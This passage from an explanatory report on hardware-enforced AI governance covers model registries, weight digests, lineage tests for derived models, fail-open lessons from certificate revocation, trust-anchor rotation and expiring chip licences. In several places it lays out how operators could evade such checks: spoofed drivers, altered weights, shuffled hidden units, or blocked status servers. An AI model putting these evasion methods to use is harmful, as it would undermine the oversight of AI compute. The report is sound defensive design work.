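A registry could then approve a single 32-byte value, the digest of the manifest, and changing any listed file would cause a mismatch. The check would also have to reject unlisted files, since they might contain code or weights.

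Some large publishers already sign their models. Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs its Granite models, although its *Signature verification* calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF has worked with Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing data and models, so that Kaggle's software signs a model at upload and its servers verify the signature.

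Few people have to verify a model's signature when they load it. As of July 2026, Maruseac described such a check in PyTorch and similar frameworks, which developers use to build and run models, as a possible future addition. It would protect users who want to avoid tampered models, but because PyTorch is open source, an operator who wanted to run a forbidden model could delete the check.

A developer's signature shows who signed a model and that it has not changed since, but not that the model is safe. Maruseac gives the example of interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs by altering a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. If a developer signs the resulting model, the signature will be valid. He adds that nobody can tell whether a model is malicious by looking at its weights, because the problem appears only when the model runs.

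Approval therefore needs a separate signed statement from whoever evaluated the model. The statement should give the model's exact digest, the tests run, the safeguards active during them, and an expiry date. OpenSSF plans to let version 2 of its format carry such claims, for example a model's score on a particular dataset. A chip could then verify who reported the score, but people would still have to decide what score is good enough and whether the test measures the danger they care about.

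### Hashing a terabyte

A program has to read every byte of a model to compute its digest. For a model of 1 TB and a processor that handles 2 GB per second, this takes

1,000 GB ÷ 2 GB/s = 500 seconds,

or more than eight minutes. Faster hardware helps. An older set of measurements from Sigstore gives 1.8 seconds to verify a 14 GB model, which would mean a little over two minutes for 1 TB. A wait of that length hardly matters for a model that stays loaded for weeks, but it is a nuisance for a cloud service that starts extra copies whenever traffic rises.

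Adding processors doesn't speed up an ordinary SHA-256 digest, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. A hash tree, like the one described earlier for lists of approved models, removes this dependence. The registry specifies a block size, and workers compute the digests of different blocks in parallel. With 100 workers, each reads 10 GB and finishes in about 5 seconds. With 64 MB blocks, the 15,625 digests total only 500 KB, so combining them takes almost no time.

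The 5-second figure assumes that storage can deliver 200 GB per second in total. One disk can't, but a 1 TB model has to be spread over many chips, and each chip could hash its own share as it arrives. Everyone must use the same block size and order, because dividing or ordering the same weights differently changes the final digest. Serving software often rearranges weights to suit the number of chips, so the check would have to hash the weights before they are rearranged and control the rearrangement, or the registry would have to list a digest for every arrangement it allows.

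### Measuring what the chip actually runs

If the driver computes the digest, an operator can alter the driver to report an approved model's digest while loading a different model. Signing the report doesn't help if the driver still supplies the digest. A component that the operator can't alter has to read the weights and compute the digest, and the registry needs attestation to verify that the component is genuine.

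Even then, the operator may be able to swap the weights after the component has read them and before the chip uses them. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) addresses this gap for the firmware of Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. The ordinary driver loads the firmware of a small controller inside the GPU without verifying it. In an earlier attack called MOLE, researchers replaced that firmware and could then copy protected data at more than 40 MB per second and change the results of AI models. A signature check alone would leave the gap open, because an attacker who controls the driver could overwrite the firmware after the check.

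Hasan moves firmware verification to the secure monitor, the most privileged software on the main processor. The monitor verifies the firmware's signature and version number, locks the memory that holds it, and only then allows it to start. The driver can't intervene between these steps. Verification took 1.34 milliseconds on average, but that was in an emulation rather than on a real GPU, and firmware is tiny compared with a large model. The design also assumes that the attacker has no physical access, which a data-centre operator does have.

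The safe order for a model would be to copy the weights into the chip's memory, lock that memory against changes, compute the digest from the locked copy, and then permit the model to run. Hashing the file on disk and copying it afterwards would leave a gap in which the weights could be changed, however fast the copying was. The weights also need protection after the model starts, because serving software that runs short of memory may move some of them to the host computer, which the operator controls, and bring them back later. With a hash tree, the chip can check each returning block using only that block and 14 digests from the tree, instead of hashing the whole terabyte again.

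Operators often load a model with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how the model behaves without altering its original weights. A check that covered only the original weights would let an approved model run with any adapter. The registry would have to list approved adapters or approve each combination of model and adapter.

Proposals for registry checks have barely addressed a harder problem, which is that the check may never begin if an operator presents a model's weights as some other kind of data. A GPU does arithmetic on blocks of numbers, and nothing in the numbers marks them as a language model rather than, say, data for a weather simulation. One remedy would be to let the chip run only approved serving programs, which accept weights only from the measuring component. That might suit a company that rents out access to a fixed set of models, but it would drastically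 restrict researchers, who write new GPU programs every day.

### Models that are almost the same

Digests identify only exact copies, but people constantly change models. They fine-tune them (train them further on new data), quantise them (store the weights at lower precision to save memory), and merge several models by averaging their weights. Each change produces a new digest. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and cites an earlier estimate that more than 60% of models there have no documented parent.

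A list of forbidden digests is very weak against a determined operator. Suppose the regulator puts Atlas 2 on the list. An operator can change the last bit of one weight, and the model will behave as before, but its digest will no longer match the one listed. The list would still help a cooperative hosting company find forgotten copies of Atlas 2 on its own servers.

A list of approved digests blocks the altered copy, but it also blocks any harmless variant until somebody registers it. For quantised models, a registry could automate much of the registration. The applicant would name the approved original, the conversion program and its settings, and the registry would repeat the conversion and check that it gets the same digest. This requires a program that gives identical results every time. Somebody would also have to decide, based on tests, that quantisation with those settings doesn't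 matter for safety.

Fine-tuning is much harder to check automatically. Repeating it can cost a lot, small differences in hardware can change the result, and the developer may not want to hand over the training data. More importantly, a true account of how a model was made wouldn't settle whether to approve it, since fine-tuning can remove the original model's safeguards.

A chain of signed claims about how each model was derived would at least record these relationships. For example, Maruseac describes a signed claim that model B is a quantised version of model A. The current OMS format needs a separate file for each claim, so a model with a long history could come with tens of files. OpenSSF is considering a single file with one signed claim per line, but Maruseac points out that somebody could delete a line. In a registry, the deleted line might record a failed safety test, so one signature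 should also cover the complete set of claims.

The chain is only as reliable as its signers, because an applicant can sign a false claim about a model's parent. True claims make withdrawals much easier. If the regulator withdraws Atlas 2 because of a hidden flaw, for example, it can use them to find every registered descendant in minutes and decide which to suspend.

A registry can also examine the model itself for signs that it was derived from another model, without relying on anyone's claims. The table compares this with the other methods.

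| Method | A harmless new variant | A forbidden model with one bit changed | A forbidden model after heavy retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Doesn't run until someone registers it | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |
| Forbidden list | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Required chain of signed claims | Runs if trusted parties signed every step | Doesn't run unless a trusted party signs a false claim | Doesn't run unless a trusted party signs a false claim |
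| Statistical lineage test against forbidden models | Runs, barring a false alarm | The test should catch it | The test may miss it |

### Statistical tests of ancestry

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest guarantees. Its test relies on the fact that a network's hidden units, the intermediate values calculated in its layers, could be in any order without affecting the output. The random numbers at the start of training determine which unit does what, and fine-tuning mostly keeps the units in the same order.

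The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model descends from the other, unit 1 tends to match unit 1, unit 2 to match unit 2, and so on. If the two models started from separate random numbers, the matches come out in random order. The test calculates a p-value, the probability that two independent models would match in order at least this well by chance. This probability is exact if the training method treats all hidden units alike, as common methods do. Only one of the models has to meet this condition, so a developer can test a suspect model without trusting its maker.

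Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2, which gave 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had extremely small p-values. One of the descendants had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

An exact p-value would let a regulator choose the rate of false alarms. If the regulator compared 2.9 million models with 100 forbidden ones and flagged every p-value below one in a million, it should expect about 290 false alarms, which is few enough for an inspector to review.

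An evader can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, since shuffling them doesn't change the model's output. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that first matches up the two models' units by how they respond to inputs. It detected every related pair they tried, including some where they had retrained whole layers from scratch. Unlike the first test, it doesn't give an exact probability, but its results for 141 independent pairs looked like those of a test that does.

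Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool for speed. It reads 100 to 300 MB of a model that would take up about 15 GB and compares the sample with a set of known base models. It identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in their main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. These numbers are small, so even if the comparisons were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.8%, and the tool might miss a fifth of derived models (95% confidence in each case).

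The 13 also exclude two cases that Bin Adil and Aamir report separately. The tool gave no verdict on a model quantised to 4 bits in a format it can't unpack, and it found no match for a model whose developers had expanded it from 32 layers to 48. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error and set their thresholds accordingly. That makes sense for a public tool, but a regulator searching for a dangerous model would also worry about the models the tool missed.

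Long fine-tuning makes some older tests that compare weights directly less reliable. *SELF* (2025) reports that two of them failed to recognise some of six fine-tuned versions of a Llama 2 model, while its own test recognised all six. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also finds that older tests weaken, and reports similarity scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned model under its new method. Both results come from the developers of the new tests, and neither uses cases chosen by people trying to hide a model's origin.

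Tests can also differ in which models they count as related. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) studied more than 110 pairs of models. Some pairs shared a base model, while others were different-sized models from one series, such as the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which have the same maker and training process. One older method did worse than chance at telling models in a series from unrelated ones. If a regulator withdrew a model because of its training data, it would want to check the rest of the series, but a test that detects only shared weights might not find those models.

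When investigators can't access a model's weights, as with a model behind a paid online service, they can still compare its answers with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) send the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent and count how often both give the same next token. They also compare the suspect with a group of unrelated control models. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any of the controls, they conclude that it is a descendant.

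Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on two collections with over 600 models in all. It found 80% to 90% of all descendants, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were descendants. That second share would fall if descendants were rare. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 models descend from a withdrawn one, and a test flags 850 of them but also 1% of the others. It would raise 990 false alarms, so more than half of the flagged models would not be descendants. Nikolić and colleagues also do not consider evaders who know about the test and change a model's answers to defeat it.

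No test that compares weights can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an old one. The new model may acquire much of the old one's ability, but its training starts from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say that their method cannot detect distillation.

A registry should run lineage tests itself, when somebody applies to register a model or an inspector suspects a problem, rather than have chips run them at loading. Its staff can investigate a doubtful result before anyone loses the use of a model, whereas a chip would have to turn a probability into an immediate yes or no. Ancestry is also only a reason to look more closely, since a descendant of a dangerous model may have lost the dangerous ability and a descendant of a safe one may have lost its safeguards.

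### Publication in place of approval

Under "verified open weights", a proposal by the Substack writer andrekramermsc, advanced chips would compute a digest of a model's weights and refuse to run or train the model unless the weights are public. This would avoid the need to judge whether models are safe. Changes made by further training would also have to be public, and several parties (three, for example) would have to verify them before training could continue. The proposal aims to prevent secret development of powerful AI without giving a central licensing body control over it.

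Publication is much easier to verify than safety. Anyone can download the files, compute the digest and compare it with the one the chip reports. But a digest doesn't show whether the weights are public, so the chip would still need a signed list of published models, which someone would have to maintain. Publishing every stage of training would also be a large undertaking, since a developer that saved a 1 TB model once an hour for 90 days would have to publish about 2,200 TB.

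The main objection is that the rule would require developers to release the weights of dangerous models. The person who proposed GPU certificates likes the idea of a hardware check, but replied that developers of closed models can at least watch for misuse. Anthropic, for example, analysed activity across many sessions and discovered an espionage campaign whose operators had split their work into innocent-looking tasks. Another reader asked how anyone would enforce the rule on all hardware, and why it would be better than ordinary legislation.

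In response, andrekramermsc called the full scheme a huge undertaking and suggested starting by verifying only that a model is the one its developer published. Signed manifests already provide half of this, and a trusted component that measures the loaded weights would provide the rest. Customers who rent a model in the cloud would have good reason to leave the check on, because they could use it to confirm that the host hadn't substituted a cheaper or altered model.

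## What goes wrong when devices depend on one fixed server address?

Whether a registry approves chips, models or both, its answer has to reach the chip. The driver in the "Atlas 2" example sends its query to a hard-coded endpoint, a server address fixed in firmware or software that the operator cannot easily change. This is the easiest check to build, but it ties every chip to one server that has to stay online, keep the same name and be run by honest people for as long as the chip runs. Petrie's later design for chip licences plans for five years, and some chips will run longer.

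A lot can happen to an address in that time. The table shows how much of the harm a signed answer would prevent.

| Event | If the chip believes whoever answers at the address | If the chip believes only signed answers |
|---|---|---|
| The server or its network fails | No answer | No answer, unless a mirror has one |
| A firewall blocks the address | No answer | No answer, unless another route is open |
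| Someone redirects the traffic | The false server can approve anything | The chip rejects the forgery and has no answer |
| The domain name lapses and a stranger registers it | The stranger can approve anything | The stranger can only withhold answers and collect requests |
| A court awards the name to someone else | The new holder can approve anything | The new holder can only withhold answers and collect requests, unless the order also covers the signing key |
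| Another body takes over the registry | The old body must hand over the name | The old body must hand over the key or sign a statement naming a new one |

TLS would not protect devices against a lapsed domain, because certificate authorities issue certificates to whoever controls the domain. Saraf and Balassiano exploited a similar weakness with deleted Hugging Face account names.

If answers are signed, the address is only a hint about where to look. A bad source can delay the chip but can't make it accept a false approval.

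A permanently fixed trust anchor is more dangerous than a fixed address, because signatures give no protection once its private key leaks. Schneier on Security's *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (2024) describes how device makers shipped products that still contained test keys from AMI, a supplier of kits for building start-up firmware. One of the private keys then leaked, and hardly anyone noticed until researchers at the security company Binarly found it in January 2023.

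### Apple's outage of November 2020

On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released macOS Big Sur, applications hung when many Mac users tried to open them. Michael Tsai's *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020) collects complaints from that day, including some from people on older versions who had not updated anything.

When a user opens an application, a part of macOS called trustd may use OCSP, the certificate-status protocol described earlier, to ask an Apple server whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. Daring Fireball's *macOS trustd bug* (2020) explains that the check was designed to let applications open when a Mac had no network connection, but apparently not to handle a reachable server that didn't respond. Online Macs therefore waited for a response, even though offline Macs worked. The developer Jeff Johnson found that blocking the connection to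 Apple's server fixed the problem.

Apple's incident report, which it posted in Mozilla's *Apple*, an entry in the browser maker's public bug tracker, gives the timeline in Pacific time:

- 11:54: successful status requests begin to decline.
- 12:46: Apple's monitoring raises an alarm, and staff confirm that the servers behind the service are healthy.
- 12:50: staff trace the fault to Apple's content delivery network (CDN), the layer of servers around the world that passes answers on to users.
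- 13:05: recovery begins.
- 13:43: traffic is back to normal.

Apple estimated that the outage affected about 60% of traffic. Apple took 52 minutes to notice it because its monitoring didn't cover every region. Pixel Envy's *Apple Memory Holes Promise of OCSP Preference* describes the outage as lasting several hours, but Apple's log lists it as 1 hour and 49 minutes.

An outage of that length would be serious for a registry with short approvals. Suppose it cut off every chip, approvals lasted one hour, and each chip renewed its approval halfway through. At 11:54 every chip would have between 30 and 60 minutes left, so the first would stop at 12:24 and the last at 12:54. Nearly three-quarters would have stopped before the alarm at 12:46. If approvals lasted a day, every chip would have at least 12 hours left and none would stop.

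The outage also drew attention to what the Macs were sending. MacRumors' *Apple Addresses Privacy Concerns Surrounding App Authentication in macOS* (2020) describes a blog post in which Jeffrey Paul complained that the requests were unencrypted and that internet providers or even the US military could see them. An eavesdropper could work out from them which application someone had just opened, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple should help Ukraine by fulfilling its promises* (2022). Macs stored each answer for only five minutes, so they sent a request almost every time the user opened a signed application.

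Apple replied that the checks had never included a user's Apple ID or the identity of the device. It also said that it had stopped logging internet addresses, and promised that over the following year it would introduce an encrypted protocol, strong protections against server failure, and a setting to let users opt out (The Eclectic Light Company, *Will Apple honour its promises on OCSP certificate checks?*, 2021).

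By the end of January 2021 Apple had added other companies' CDNs to its own. 9to5Mac reports that Apple made some of the promised changes, but the opt-out from the checks never appeared. By 26 September 2023 Apple had removed the list of promises from its support page, according to Michael Tsai's *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023). The Eclectic Light Company's *Why is Apple so reluctant for the offline Mac?* (2023) suggests that Apple may be reluctant to offer the opt-out because malicious software might use it to turn the checks off.

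On an AI chip that failed open in the same way, Johnson's harmless workaround would let an operator run forbidden models.

### How web browsers came to ignore missing answers

Web browsers had the same choice between failing open and failing closed, and most failed open, accepting a website's certificate even when they got no answer about its status. Certificate authorities' status servers were sometimes slow or down, and hotel and airport networks often block everything, including status requests, until the user logs in. If browsers had failed closed, one authority's outage would have locked people out of every website that used its certificates.

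This made revocation unreliable against the attackers it was meant to stop. Suppose a thief steals a bank's private key and the certificate authority revokes the bank's certificate. To impersonate the bank, the thief has to intercept a customer's traffic, and a thief who can do that can usually block the browser's status request too. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate.

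One partial remedy was stapling, in which the website regularly fetches a signed statement of its certificate's status and sends it to each visitor along with the certificate. A website could also request a certificate with a "Must-Staple" flag, which told browsers to refuse the connection if the statement was missing. This fails closed, but the website has a strong incentive to keep the statement current. Few sites wanted the flag. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, says in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that only a very small percentage of its subscribers requested it.

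Stapling suits AI chips better than it suited the web. The operator would have to fetch fresh approvals and give them to the chip, which would need no network connection of its own. Blocking the approvals would gain the operator nothing, because the chip would not run the model without them.

### Why Let's Encrypt closed its status service

In August 2023 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to stop requiring authorities to run OCSP servers (zhullyb, *How's Mozilla CRLite going now*, 2025). Let's Encrypt announced in July 2024 that it would close its own and did so on 6 August 2025. It now publishes revocations only in signed lists, called certificate revocation lists.

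Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason Let's Encrypt ended this service. Whenever a browser used it to check a certificate, Let's Encrypt could see which website the user was visiting and from which internet address. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep this information, but it could have kept it by accident, or a government could have forced it to. Downloading a list of revoked certificates doesn't reveal this information. The other reason was the effort of running the service, which handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak in 2025.

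A registry would have far less traffic. If five million chips held approvals that lasted a day and renewed them halfway through, the registry would receive

5,000,000 ÷ 43,200 seconds ≈ 116 requests per second.

Let's Encrypt's CDN handled more than 140,000 requests per second and passed only 15,000 of them to Let's Encrypt's own servers. A CDN can't reuse answers that contain a nonce, so a registry that required nonces would have to sign every answer itself, but 116 answers per second is still a small load. Recovering from an outage could be much harder, because if all five million chips had stopped and each retried every second, the servers would face five million requests per second as they came back.

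Let's Encrypt's shutdown of its OCSP server also shows how to retire an address safely. The server's address was written in certificates that lasted 90 days. Let's Encrypt stopped including the address in new certificates on 7 May 2025 and switched the server off 91 days later, when every certificate containing it had expired. If the address had been in the firmware of millions of devices, Let's Encrypt could not have known when the last device stopped using it.

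Some software still depended on these services. Aas (2024) warned in *Intent to End OCSP Service* that programs other than browsers might be affected. Google's certificate authority postponed the end of its OCSP support to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time to stop depending on it, according to Google Trust Services' *OCSP Support Update* (2025).

Designers who use published lists must still choose whether devices fail open or closed. A browser without the latest revocation list still accepts a revoked certificate, because the list names only certificates to reject. A chip that needs a list of approved models can't run anything without that list. For AI chips, only failing closed constrains an uncooperative operator. This becomes tolerable if the chip can keep running for a while on its last valid approval, as with an expiring chip licence.

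### How to replace a trust anchor

A trust anchor needs replacing if a thief copies its private key, the holder loses that key, or the cryptography behind it weakens. The chip must be able to accept the replacement without also accepting a forged one.

One way is to keep the anchor's public keys in a numbered root file, like the one in The Update Framework. The chip leaves the factory with root file 1. To change the keys, the registry publishes root file 2, which the chip accepts only if the holders of both the old and the new keys have signed it. The old keys' signatures show that the change is authorised. The new keys' signatures show that somebody holds the new private keys, so a copying error can't leave every chip with an anchor that nobody can use.

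The chip has to install root files in order. Suppose it spends six years in a warehouse with root file 1 while the registry reaches file 4. The keys in file 1 can verify only file 2, which contains the keys for file 3, and so on. Mirrors must therefore keep every root file the registry has ever published. The chip must also accept an expired root file, but only to install the next one. Otherwise, a chip that missed an update could be unable to install it later.

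That problem may soon affect ordinary computers. According to Windows Forum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026), supported Windows devices that update directly from Microsoft need certain updates by 17 May or 19 June 2027. Devices that miss these updates may lose access to Windows Update, the service that would normally deliver them.

An operator could try to restore an earlier root file whose keys have since leaked. A chip can prevent this by burning one fuse bit for each new root file. It needs few bits because root changes are rare. If the registry published a new file every two years, 16 bits would last 32 years. But fuses can't protect the chip in the warehouse, which has never received file 2 and would accept a forged version signed with stolen keys. The registry can reduce this risk by giving the original keys to several independent holders, requiring more than one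 of them to sign, and destroying the old private keys once file 2 is in use.

A sufficiently large quantum computer would make replacing the keys urgent, because it could work out the private key from the public one for the signature schemes that most devices use today. Nobody has built such a computer, and predictions of when someone will differ widely. Once it exists, its owner could forge the signatures on the next root file, and a chip with only the old keys couldn't distinguish the forgery from the genuine file. The chip therefore needs to receive a quantum-resistant key, and the code to verify its signatures, while the old signatures are still trustworthy.

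NIST, the American standards agency, published its first standards for quantum-resistant signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, in August 2024. ML-DSA is suitable for everyday use, but even its smallest version has public keys of 1,312 bytes and signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with 32 and 64 bytes for Ed25519, a common scheme today. SLH-DSA's security depends only on the strength of a digest function, and its public keys can be as small as 32 bytes. Its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes, which would be a burden on every approval but hardly matters for a root file that changes every few years. A new chip could have a built-in SLH-DSA key that it uses only to verify new root files.

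### The end of Microsoft's 2011 certificates

Microsoft recently carried out a replacement of this kind on a very large scale. Secure Boot makes a computer's firmware verify the signature of start-up software before running it. The firmware holds a list of trusted certificates and a list of forbidden software, and only holders of a more powerful key can change either list. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), all Windows devices had carried the same Microsoft certificates since Secure Boot was introduced. Those certificates date from 2011 and expired in 2026.

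| 2011 certificate | What it signs | Expired |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | Changes to the trusted and forbidden lists | 24 June 2026 |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | Start-up software from other companies | 27 June 2026 |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | The Windows boot loader, which starts Windows | 19 October 2026 |

Microsoft issued replacement Secure Boot certificates in 2023 and included them in Windows updates from May 2025, but installing those updates alone didn't add the certificates to the firmware. Most consumer PCs didn't get the automatic rollout until June 2026, the month the first old certificates expired, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026).

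Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* reports that the June dates passed without a mass outage. Computers with expired certificates still start and receive ordinary Windows updates, but Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says they can no longer receive new protections for the start-up process, including additions to the forbidden list. They can still receive the new certificates. Microsoft has not said how many computers lack them, and the rollout was still under way in September.

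Many of the difficulties came from firmware that had never had to update its certificates before. Microsoft calls this the first global large-scale certificate update to Secure Boot. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) describes a question session in July at which administrators reported problems that neither Microsoft nor the manufacturers could fully explain. One administrator, who managed more than 7,000 HP laptops, found in tests that installing the certificates made the machines demand their disk-encryption recovery keys. Another had about 700 HP laptops that accepted the new certificates for start-up software but not the one that authorises later changes. A user said that HP had dropped some older models from its list because their firmware storage was too small for the new certificates. These accounts come from people who had problems, so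 they don't show how common the failures were.

Resetting a computer's firmware to factory settings can undo even a successful update. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) warns that if those settings contain only the 2011 certificates, the computer will not start the newly signed Windows boot loader. The owner then has to restore the missing certificate from a USB stick.

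The expiry also didn't make computers distrust the old certificates. In 2022 Microsoft fixed a flaw called Baton Drop in the Windows boot loader, but computers continued to trust the earlier, vulnerable versions because their signatures were still valid. For that reason, the US National Security Agency warned administrators in its *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* not to consider the threat fully dealt with. In 2024 Microsoft offered a way to revoke the old certificate, but administrators have to switch it on by hand. If they do so before installing the new certificate, the computer may not start.

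Few administrators took that step. Infobae's *Un software espía infectó equipos con Windows que tenían todas las actualizaciones* (2026) relays a report by the security company Kaspersky on BlackX, malicious software that uses Baton Drop to run before Windows starts. Kaspersky found it in early 2026 in attacks on diplomatic organisations in Central Asia. The attackers already had administrator rights on the victims' networks, and every victim's Windows was fully updated. The certificate's expiry in October didn't fix the vulnerability, because computers accept the old boot loaders until somebody adds the certificate to the forbidden list. Microsoft has given no date for doing this automatically.

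Microsoft had good reason to let computers with expired certificates start, since the alternative was to disable every computer that had missed the update. A registry could avoid this dilemma because its approvals expire, whereas a signature on an old boot loader remains usable for years. After a key change, the registry would sign new approvals only with the new keys. A chip that had missed the change would run until its last approval expired and would then have to install the new root file. A chip could also drop the old keys automatically once it had verified an approval with the new ones, so nobody would have to remember to remove them or get the order right.

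### A specification without a fixed address

This design would let a chip find its registry, and keep trusting the right one, over a working life of many years. The numbers are starting points that a registry would need to test.

1. The chip's silicon contains the 32-byte digest of root file 1, and ordinary storage holds the file itself. The file names three independent key holders, each with an Ed25519 key and an SLH-DSA key. A new root file needs both signatures from at least two of the holders, which take up about 16 KB.

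2. The registry signs a directory of at least five addresses. They use different domain registrars, network companies and countries, so one failure or court order can't remove them all. The host computer starts with a copy of the directory and gets newer ones along with its approvals. Operators can add their own mirrors or bring in approvals on a physical drive.

3. The host tries the addresses in random order and waits at most five seconds for each. It treats silence, an error message and an invalid signature alike, as no answer. If every address fails, it waits for a random time before trying again and lengthens the wait after each round, up to an hour, so that chips don't all return at once.

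4. The chip encrypts any live request with a public key that the registry has signed. A mirror, or a stranger who has taken over a lapsed domain, can then see when a request arrived and from which network address, but not which chip or model it concerns.

5. Each approval has a fixed lifetime, such as seven days for most models and one day for the most dangerous. The chip starts trying to renew halfway through and warns the operator if it can't, so the operator has time to find another route or save any work in progress. When the approval expires, the chip stops the model.

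6. The chip accepts root files only in numerical order and burns a fuse for each one. The mirrors keep all of them. An expired root file can authorise its successor but nothing else.

7. When the registry changes its keys, it signs approvals with both the old and the new keys for a year, and chips report which root file they have when they renew. The registry then contacts the owners of chips that have fallen behind before it stops using the old keys. Manufacturers put the new root file into the factory settings of new chips and firmware, and leave spare storage for larger keys.

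8. Once a year the registry takes its busiest address offline for a day, and every two years it replaces one holder's keys whether or not anything is wrong with them. It tries each replacement on a small sample of every chip model and firmware version first, while the old keys still work.

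## Can a chip be licensed without a live connection, and can its owner skip the check?

Nobody can reliably send a shutdown signal to a smuggled chip in a shielded room with no network. But the chip can stop by itself if it needs permission to keep running and that permission expires. In offline licensing, the permission is a signed, expiring file that can be delivered by courier or over a network.

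The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed licences of this kind for data-centre AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). A hardened security module on each chip would stop the chip working unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. The firmware condition matters as much as the licence because owners would have to install security fixes to keep their chips running, whereas hardly any of the vulnerable Ollama servers described earlier were upgraded.

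Supporters don't claim that such a lock is unbreakable. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), firmware licensing can reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but it can't replace export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) presents offline licensing as a future option if the risks of AI development come to warrant it or if the buyers are less trusted.

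### A licence measured in clock cycles

Petrie's 2024 design is a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. It relies on protections that the H100 already seems to have, judging by Nvidia's public documents. Each licence contains a chip's number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The regulator signs the whole file. The chip then does the following:

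1. After starting with verified firmware, it looks for a licence in its memory. The owner can store several, so work doesn't have to stop when one runs out.

2. It verifies the regulator's signature and checks that the licence is for this chip, that the allowance is plausible, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.

3. It records the licence number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.

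4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use them up in

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds,

or 6.8 days. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow running time. Other units are possible. *Resourced Authority* (2026) lists arithmetic operations, tokens, running time and calls to outside tools, and points out that a chip can only attest to quantities it can measure. The unit makes an enormous difference to the numbers. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so an allowance of 10^15 operations would last about a second instead of a week.

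### Ten thousand switches on one chip

Firmware has a single point of failure, because an owner who defeats the one licence check controls the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls something the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and works like this:

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero and the block generates a random 128-bit nonce.

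2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and the owner sends them to the licensing authority.

3. The authority signs a licence for each nonce and returns the licences.

4. The block verifies its licence with a public key built into the circuit, then increases its allowance.

5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

If even a few blocks stop, the chip's results become useless. The blocks' security doesn't rely on anything outside them being trustworthy, so the owner can handle all the messages. They also hold no secret key that a thief could extract, which is an advantage over attestation. But because the public key is part of the circuit, nobody can replace it later. That conflicts with the previous section's recommendation to use replaceable root keys, and it makes guarding the matching private key even more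 important.

This is a paper design, not a tested chip. Petrie estimates the size of a block from a published circuit for verifying signatures, which needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, plus some for the rest of the block, that makes about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie treats this as the share of the chip's area.

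*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protecting such small circuits against physical attack takes considerable extra space. Even so, blocks ten times as large would take up only 5% of the chip, or 0.5% if there were only 1,000 of them. Engineering may be the bigger difficulty, since Petrie acknowledges that placing thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

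The design also requires that nonces don't repeat. A footnote in Petrie's paper estimates how many licences an authority might issue in five years:

1,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licences a day × 5 years × 365 days = 3.65 trillion.

The footnote gives the result as 36 trillion, which is ten times too many. With 10,000 blocks per chip, the number used elsewhere in the paper, the total would be 36.5 trillion, so the error may be in the number of blocks. The error makes no practical difference, because the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10^26 with the smaller total and 1 in 10^25 with the larger. A faulty random-number generator is a much more likely cause of repeats, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness.

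Having many blocks helps if an attacker must defeat each one separately. Suppose an attacker could disable a block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time. The chance of succeeding with all 10,000 would be

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

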